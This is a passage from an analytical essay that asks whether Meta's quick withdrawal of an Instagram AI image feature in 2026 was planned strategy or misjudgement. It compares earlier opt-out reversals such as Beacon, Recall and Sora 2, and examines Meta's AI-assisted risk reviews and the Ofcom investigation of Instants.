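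Zuckerberg's apology that day was much fuller than Meta's notice of July 2026. In Facebook's *Announcement* (2007) he wrote "I apologize for it", admitted that the company had taken too long to respond, and identified the opt-out design as the problem. He wrote that Facebook had "missed the right balance", a phrase close to the one Meta used nearly 19 years later. Meta's chief executive had publicly explained what was wrong with such a default long before Muse Image, which bears on how much the July reaction could have surprised the company.

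Beacon continued after the apology. Partner sites could still send Facebook information about users who had turned Beacon off, although Facebook promised not to store that information. Lane became the named plaintiff in a class action in 2008, and in 2009 Facebook agreed to close Beacon and pay $9.5 million, much of it to set up a privacy foundation. Facebook revived the idea in 2011, letting apps automatically post what users were reading or listening to once those users had approved the app.

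### Microsoft's Recall

Recall takes regular snapshots of a Windows computer's screen and lets the owner search them later. Microsoft unveiled it on 20 May 2024, and BetaNews' *Microsoft postpones Recall* reports that the company originally planned to enable it by default. Security experts objected to software that captured the screen automatically in the background, according to GeekWire. Microsoft encrypted the snapshots and kept them on the computer, but an intruder might have found months of someone's activity in one place. The snapshots could also include messages and photos from other people, who couldn't opt out because it wasn't their computer.

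Microsoft backed down on Recall before customers could use it. On 7 June it announced that Recall would stay off unless the owner turned it on, and on 13 June it postponed the wide release planned for the 18th so that volunteer testers could try it first. It explained both decisions in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Announcing an aggressive default a month early is an easy way to measure a backlash, as May's account would predict, but it is also an ordinary way to discover a mistake before it does much damage.

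Recall became generally available on 25 April 2025, the day Microsoft published *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025). It was still opt-in after the delay, and it is the clearest example among these cases of a company keeping a product and changing only its terms. Microsoft has since begun testing Context Vault, which TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* calls a "reined-in alternative".

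### AI images in Google Earth

Three weeks after Meta's withdrawal, Google removed an AI feature even faster. On 30 July 2026, it let Google Earth's web users alter satellite and aerial pictures by describing what they wanted to see. Horowitz (2026), in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, suggested restoring the ruins of Pompeii or adding a cabin beside a lake. Google withdrew the feature the next day, Michigan Public reported in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

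The objections came from people who use satellite pictures to check facts. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) lists open-source investigators, media-literacy experts and journalists. One of them, Henk van Ess, added a fake nuclear reactor to a satellite image, and Combs (2026) used the edited image to illustrate *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature*. An image like that could mislead a newspaper, or a government during a crisis.

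Google gave a more specific explanation than Meta. In a statement carried by Android Authority, it said it had seen people sharing generated pictures that seemed to break its policies, and that it was removing the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails". The wording implies that Google hoped to bring the feature back. Google also said the pictures had carried watermarks and had not appeared in other people's view of Google Earth.

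Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, groups Google's feature with Meta's, though she says Meta's lasted a week when it actually lasted three days. Both companies launched their features quickly and withdrew them quickly. But Google had not enrolled anyone's photos or purchases, so an opt-in would not have fixed the problem. People who wanted to fake a satellite picture would have opted in. May's template, which is about companies overreaching on consent, doesn't explain quick reversals of AI products that take nothing from people by default.

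### Meta's training on Europeans' posts

An opt-out default can also stay in place despite years of objections. In 2024 Meta told European users that it would begin training AI on adults' public posts unless they objected. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and that June Meta postponed the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

Meta returned to the plan in April 2025, again including adults by default unless they objected. It notified people in its apps and by email, linked to an objection form, and left out private messages and the accounts of under-18s. The Irish regulator had obtained clearer notices, an easier form and more time to object. In May it let Meta proceed but asked for a report on how well the safeguards worked.

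A German consumer association then asked the Cologne court to stop the training, but the court refused, and Meta began on 27 May 2025. In August, another German court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's request for an emergency order because the court saw no urgency. Neither court gave a final judgment on whether the training was lawful, and Meta kept its default in the meantime.

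This default was probably at least as unpopular as the one Meta dropped in July 2026, judging by noyb's survey of German users. May attributes the speed of the July reversal to critics with "real leverage", such as unions and talent agencies. The European critics also had leverage, including the power to go to court, but they lost.

Two differences may explain why Meta held out. The @-mention feature produced pictures that a journalist could show to the people in them, which training rarely does. Meta also had more to lose in Europe, where an opt-in for training could have left it without most of the posts it wanted.

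### The cases side by side

The table gives the time from launch or announcement to the first major change.

| Case | Included by default | Who could be harmed | First major change | Main pressure | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's @-mention feature, 2026 | Adults' public Instagram accounts | People in the photos, artists | Removed after 3 days | Actors' union, talent agency, privacy groups | No sign of a return by early December |
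| Sora 2, 2025 | Copyrighted characters and dead public figures, but not living people | Copyright owners, bereaved families | Opt-in for characters promised after 3 days | Studios, agencies | Whole app closed in April 2026 |
| Beacon, 2007 | Purchases on partner sites | Buyers | Opt-in after about 3 weeks | Users, campaigners, advertisers | Closed under a legal settlement |
| Recall, 2024 | Snapshots of the screen | Computer owners, people they wrote to | Opt-in after 18 days, before release | Security experts | Released as an opt-in in 2025 |
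| Google Earth images, 2026 | Nobody's personal content | People misled by fakes | Removed after 1 day | Investigators, journalists | Google promised stronger guardrails |
| Meta's European training, 2024–25 | Adults' public posts | People who had posted, people in their photos | Postponed in 2024, before it began | Irish regulator | Went ahead in 2025, still opt-out |

In May's account, companies "retreat to something more defensible". OpenAI, Facebook and Microsoft did so by making their features opt-in. Meta removed the @-mention feature instead, so it fits the pattern less neatly, unless Muse Image without Instagram usernames counts as the more defensible product.

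The apology in May's template is also less common than he implies. Facebook gave a full one in 2007, and OpenAI apologised over the Cranston videos, which had broken its own rules. Neither Altman's post about characters nor Meta's 2026 notice contained an apology. The template also leaves out courts and regulators, though a lawsuit ended Beacon and an Irish regulator delayed Meta's training for most of a year.

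### What a list of reversals leaves out

A list of famous reversals can't be used to estimate how often companies overreach on purpose, though Stan's title and May's template both suggest that this happens all the time. Statisticians call the problem selection on the outcome. The list includes only features that drew a protest large enough to succeed, and omits those that nobody minded and those that people disliked but the company kept.

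Suppose, for example, that companies launch 200 features with opt-out defaults and reverse 10 of them after protests. They might have overreached deliberately in only those 10 cases, which would make the rate of deliberate overreach 5%. If they also did so in 140 cases that were never reversed, the rate would be 75%. All 10 reversals could also have been honest misjudgements, with no deliberate overreach in any of the 200 launches. A journalist collecting reversals would find the same 10 stories in all three scenarios.

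The cases missing from May's short list could support either side. If companies push as far as they can and retreat only when forced, their most successful defaults are the ones nobody noticed, and the list understates the problem. But the list makes the industry look worse than it is if most opt-out defaults are harmless conveniences that users would have chosen anyway.

OpenAI officials described Sora's opt-out for characters as a continuation of the company's existing policy on image generation. The same approach had therefore lasted in one product before OpenAI dropped it from Sora within three days. Readers of a list of withdrawn features would see only the Sora case and conclude that OpenAI could not sustain such a policy.

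Slow changes are also easy to leave out of comparisons like this. In August 2026, Parmar reported in *Windows 11 is dropping its worst OneDrive dark pattern* that Microsoft would let users fully opt out of automatic backups to OneDrive, its online storage service, after years of complaints. A list compiled a month earlier would not have included this change, which came too slowly to fit the pattern of a company launching a feature, measuring the backlash and quickly withdrawing it.

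Adding Meta's European training to the comparison helps only a little, because that case is famous too. A better study would start with every opt-out feature that a few large companies launched over several years, whether or not anyone complained, and record what happened to each. This would measure only how often companies reverse themselves. To learn how often they overreached on purpose, researchers would also need evidence from before the launches, such as internal forecasts of the reaction or a milder version kept ready in case of protest.

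## Whether the launch was a mistake

May makes his case in Creative Bloq as a columnist would, with jokes and comparisons. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. Meta chose a default that required nobody's consent.
2. The backlash was predictable.
3. Similar launches had gone the same way, with Sora 2 as the example.
4. Meta defended its intentions in the withdrawal notice.

May concludes that the launch looks like strategy. The premises are largely true, but a company that sincerely expected people to like the feature could also have picked the default that made it work on its first day, ignored foreseeable objections, repeated OpenAI's error and then insisted it had meant well. The conclusion needs evidence that distinguishes a planned retreat from a sincere launch.

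### Four meanings of "mistake"

People who argue about whether Meta made a mistake may be disagreeing about the word. It could mean any of these:

- **A technical accident.** Software does something nobody intended, such as switching on a setting because of a bug.
- **A misjudgement of public reaction.** The company builds what it meant to build but is wrong about how people will respond.
- **A failure of internal review.** The staff or software responsible for catching problems before launch miss one.
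- **A moral wrong.** The company should not have done it, whatever it expected and however people reacted.

The evidence rules out only one kind of mistake, a technical accident. Meta announced the feature, suggested uses for it and documented the settings that turned it off. Tubefilter reported that when critics objected, a spokesperson defended the design by saying that adults could "opt out with just a couple clicks". Meta would have had no reason to defend the design if it had been the result of a bug.

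The other three can all be true at once. A reviewer might overlook a problem, executives might then misjudge the reaction, and the people in the pictures would still have been wronged. If it is wrong to let strangers make pictures of a woman who never agreed, Meta wronged her however long it planned to keep the feature.

May's comparison with a burglar fits the claim that Meta knowingly did something wrong, but it doesn't support the further claim that Meta was testing how much people would tolerate. A burglar deliberately does wrong, but not to test how the householder will react.

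### Meta's statement as evidence

May thinks Meta's statement "rather gives the game away", because the company claimed that it had intended to give people control. But Meta had reasons to say this whether it had planned its retreat or was surprised. In either case it would want to look well-meaning, and its lawyers would probably advise against admitting fault, since someone might sue.

Meta never called the launch a mistake. The phrase "missed the mark" comes closest to describing a misjudgement, since it implies an acceptable aim and a poor result, but it is so common that little can be inferred from Meta's use of it. In 2007 Zuckerberg named the opt-out design as Beacon's fault, so the company could be specific when it wanted to be. The 2026 notice is vaguer, which makes it a worse apology but doesn't suggest that Meta had a plan.

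### What each account predicts

The strategy account and the misjudgement account lead to different expectations about what happened inside Meta and afterwards.

| Evidence | If Meta followed a strategy | If Meta misjudged the reaction | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal warnings | Executives had a forecast of the backlash and launched to test it | Nobody warned them, or they thought the warnings exaggerated | Nothing published |
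| A prepared fallback | A milder version was ready to replace the feature | Nothing was ready | Meta removed the feature without replacing it |
| Speed of retreat | Fast, because executives had agreed on when to withdraw | Fast or slow, depending on the pressure | Three days |
| A later return | Likely, in a milder form and with less attention | Less likely, unless Meta redesigned it around consent | No sign of one by early December 2026 |

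An internal memo warning of trouble would fit both accounts, because executives can hear that a feature will annoy people and still expect the complaints to fade within a week. Underestimating the reaction in this way is probably the most plausible version of the misjudgement account. But a memo setting out when to withdraw the feature and what to offer instead would strongly favour May's account.

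Meta did not offer a replacement, which counts slightly against May's account. He describes companies retreating "to something more defensible", and Meta already had such an option in its opt-in tool, "Your likeness". It could have announced on 10 July that users could still make pictures of friends who had agreed, but its notice did not mention the tool. May could answer that Meta wanted to protect Muse Image itself, and that the @-mention feature was expendable.

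The opt-in tool shows that Meta knew how to ask permission, so it chose its default deliberately. That does not mean Meta planned to abandon the default.

Alexandr Wang's remark to Axios that Meta was being "thoughtful" about next steps also favours the misjudgement account, but only very slightly. Executives say such things while a company is still deciding, but also when they have already decided and are not ready to announce it.

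### Whether Meta expected the backlash

May argues that the backlash was predictable, citing SAG-AFTRA's description of the launch as "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment". He reads this as the language of an organisation that "saw this coming from a mile off". But the union posted it two days after the launch, when the backlash was already under way. Taken literally, the phrase also supports the rival account, because a company that miscalculated public sentiment did not expect the reaction it got.

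The union had no access to Meta's deliberations, so its choice of words doesn't show what executives thought. Its later statement to Reuters is more useful to May. According to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, a spokesperson called the dangers of digital replicas "well known to all" and the feature "unwise". CAA's complaint about Sora 2 the previous October was a more specific warning, and anyone at Meta who followed the industry could have read it.

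A memo from Reality Labs, which develops Meta's smart glasses, is direct evidence that another part of the company has tried to anticipate its critics. Biometric Update (2026) quotes the memo's plan to launch NameTag, an unreleased face-recognition system, when "many civil society groups that we would expect to attack us" would be busy with other concerns. The memo dates from May 2025, according to SAN's *Why Meta is waiting for the right moment to introduce smart glasses*, and The New York Times revealed it the following February.

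The memo is evidence that Meta sometimes considers how privacy groups will react. But Reality Labs was planning to avoid a backlash, whereas in May's account a company provokes one to measure it. If the people behind Muse Image thought as Reality Labs did, they would have wanted the @-mention feature to go unnoticed, and the backlash meant their plan had failed.

Meta also had commercial reasons to want the feature to last. PYMNTS's *Meta's AI Image Model Puts Instagram to Work* (2026) reports that the company expected AI capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, nearly twice the previous year's. It quotes Ralph Schackart, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, who wanted "more proof points of both adoption and commercialization". A popular feature could have provided evidence of adoption, but Meta withdrew this one after three days.

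The best argument for the strategy account comes from Clara Fulks, the digital-literacy consultant. She told Straight Arrow that the withdrawal had helped Meta in the press, because discussion now centred on one part of the product rather than on the image generator. Meta could have used the @-mention feature the way negotiators sometimes use a demand they are willing to drop, to make the rest look reasonable.

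However, even if removing the @-mention feature helped protect the generator, Meta may not have planned it that way. Much of the anger in July was about that feature, so Muse Image would have drawn less criticism without it. Including the feature only to remove it later would have been an odd way to protect the generator.

### Why a quick retreat settles little

Fulks had never seen Meta pull a feature faster. Social Media Today, a trade publication, wrote that the speed "shows that Meta is paying attention", though it also counted the launch among the company's "blatant errors in judgment". Both judgements are reasonable, but Meta's attention does not show whether the launch was a mistake or a deliberate test, because a company that launched a feature to measure the backlash would also have to pay close attention.

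The quick retreat is weak evidence about whether the launch was strategic or a misjudgement. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a reader initially considers the two equally likely and estimates that a quick retreat would follow 60% of strategic launches and 50% of misjudged ones. The retreat would then raise the probability of strategy from 50% to only about 55%. Neither estimate should be near 100%, because a strategist would keep the feature if the backlash were mild, and a company caught by surprise might wait for the critics to tire.

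Out of 200 such launches, 100 of each kind, 60 strategic ones and 50 misjudged ones would end in a quick retreat. Strategy would therefore account for 60 of the 110 retreats:

$$P(\text{strategy} \mid \text{retreat}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.55$$

A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the launch was a mistake would move to about 55% after the withdrawal. Someone who started at 20% would move to 23%, and someone who started at 80% would move to 83%. People who disagreed about Meta before the withdrawal should still disagree almost as much afterwards.

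Other evidence could do more, as these equally invented figures show:

| Evidence | Chance if strategy | Chance if misjudgement | Belief in strategy, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick retreat | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| No return within five months | 70% | 90% | 44% |
| A retreat plan written before launch | 40% | 4% | 91% |

A written plan to withdraw the feature would be persuasive evidence that Meta launched it as a deliberate strategy, because a company that meant to keep the feature would rarely have such a plan. Most companies using that strategy might not write their plans down, but the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a written plan is if the withdrawal was planned than if it wasn't.

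May could reply that he is relying on a pattern, but counting famous reversals adds no evidence, because a list of them includes only launches that ended in retreat. Without that selection, five independent retreats, each with the same 60-to-50 ratio, would raise the reader's belief from 50% to about 71%.

Regulatory pressure in India is another possible reason for the speed. Straight Arrow cites a report in The Economic Times that India's government planned to examine whether the image tool complied with its deepfake rules. India had tightened those rules in February, cutting the deadline for removing illegal content from 36 hours to three. Fulks pointed out that Meta has a large presence in India. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it remains a guess because Meta had launched the tool in the United States first and cited only "feedback" in its notice.

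### Whether internal review failed

Someone at Meta should have asked before the launch how people would feel about strangers making pictures of them. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described internal documents about how the company checked new features, including a plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

Under the old system, human assessors had to approve an update before a product team could release it to billions of users. Under the new one, the team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People could still review a project if it raised new risks or the team wanted more advice, but the product team would decide whether to request that review.

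Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Allyn and Bond reported that the documents showed Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Former employees disagreed about the change. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, warned that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges their teams partly on how quickly they launch. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, with human checks. Another former employee called faster assessment almost "self-defeating", saying that outsiders who scrutinized Meta's launches regularly found problems the company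 should have taken more seriously.

The new review system was in place by March 2026, four months before Muse Image. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, described it on the company's behalf in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and Protti wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". In most cases AI does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and focus on the most novel and high-impact problems.

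A tool that let people depict strangers by typing a username was surely both novel and high-impact. If the system worked as Protti described, experts examined it. That leaves three possibilities:

- The product team or the software treated the feature as routine, and no expert looked at it closely.
- Experts examined it and approved it.
- Experts objected, and executives launched it anyway.

Automation would be to blame only if the feature had passed review as routine. If executives overruled their experts, the review worked and the executives were at fault. Meta has not published the assessment, and no document about it has leaked.

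The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, had argued that AI was the wrong tool for risk assessment. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) said that a proper assessment includes social context and public perception, and that AI will miss new risks because it can only repeat patterns from earlier assessments. The claim about AI is too sweeping, and it doesn't fit this case well because the objection to the @-mention feature was an old one. Software that merely compared the feature with Sora 2 and Beacon should have flagged it.

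Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji are more convincing about who sets the standard. Executives decide how much risk Meta will accept, and a system trained on the company's past approvals would learn that level of risk. Human reviewers can also approve bad ideas. According to EPIC's article, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved a policy that let chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

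### The investigation of Instagram Instants

A British investigation may reveal more about how Meta reviews Instagram features. On 6 October 2026, the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) began examining whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instants before launching it in May. Instants lets people send photos that disappear after the recipient views them. According to The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026), the app sends each photo immediately and offers an "undo" button, and many users sent pictures they had only meant to try out. Like the @-mention feature, Instants included people who had done nothing.

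The Online Safety Act requires a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to children and of illegal content. Fox (2026) reported in *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act* that this is Ofcom's first investigation of Meta under the Act. Ofcom had only opened a case, although The News International's opening sentence could lead readers to think the regulator had already found a breach.

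Meta disputes the suspicion. Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks* reports that Meta says it carried out a risk analysis, briefed Ofcom several times before the launch and will cooperate. Meta also pointed to safeguards such as blocking screenshots and forwarding. If Meta did carry out the analysis, the dispute is about whether it was good enough. A company that breaks the rules can face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

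The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a British suicide-prevention charity, had asked Ofcom a year earlier to investigate Meta's risk assessments. It argued that an adequate assessment would have identified risks that Meta was "now rushing to close". Meta's withdrawal of the image feature after three days does not by itself show that its risk assessment was inadequate, because executives can accept a risk that an assessment correctly identified.

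A finding against Meta over Instants would make a review failure in July more plausible, since the two launches were about two months apart. But it would not show what happened to the @-mention feature, because that feature raised different risks and Meta had launched it in the United States.

### Two corrections to May's case

An opt-out existed from launch, contrary to May's claim that the feature "gave people control only after it had already been used without asking". Android Authority was directing readers to the switches on the morning of 8 July, and anyone who used them before a stranger tagged their account stayed out entirely. But the control was unannounced, and it was also incomplete, since MacRumors warned the same day that some users might not see the switches yet. May compares the feature to a door with no lock, and for users who had never heard of the opt-out, it was not much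 better than that.

May also objects that a portfolio "isn't the same thing as a training set or a remixing playground". "Remixing playground" fairly describes the @-mention feature, but the feature used photos as reference images and did not train a model on them. An illustrator who confused the two could wrongly conclude from the withdrawal that Meta had stopped training on public posts.

Neither correction weakens his moral complaint much. People can't use a setting they don't know about, and an illustrator may resent both uses of her work.

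### Defaults and bargaining power

May's claim that default settings favour the platform is stronger than his claim about strategy. He calls such defaults "the commercially convenient position to start from". Adults' Instagram accounts are public by default, and Meta trains its AI on Europeans' public posts unless they object. Fulks told Straight Arrow that Instagram's wider setting for reusing people's content was still on by default after the withdrawal.

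Meta's defaults often favour the company, but not always. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz Lead Letter Demanding Answers From Meta* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a group of US senators, citing a court filing, asked Zuckerberg why Meta had delayed making young users' accounts private by default. But Meta excluded under-18s' accounts from the @-mention feature, and "Your likeness" is opt-in.

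This claim is also hard to reconcile with May's account of strategy. If an opt-out default is valuable because few people change it, Meta had good reason to hope this one would stay in place. Commercial convenience can explain the launch even if Meta never planned to withdraw the feature.

May is also largely right that freelancers lack the leverage of unions and talent agencies. CAA could complain to Meta directly on behalf of film stars, and SAG-AFTRA could speak for a large membership. A freelance illustrator can post a complaint or close her account, but Meta would hardly notice. SAG-AFTRA also signed the coalition's later letter to Zuckerberg, which Public Citizen published, but no trade body for photographers or illustrators appears to have signed it.

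It is harder to show that leverage caused the reversal. Meta named no critics in its notice, and ordinary users and journalists had complained before the union did. Meta also removed the feature for all accounts, including freelancers', on the same afternoon.

That correction covered style as well as faces. When Hillary Grigonis tested the feature for Digital Camera World, she found that users could copy a photographer's style by tagging the photographer's account. The withdrawal ended copying by username. A dispute about style alone would test May's claim better, because film stars would have less reason to join it.
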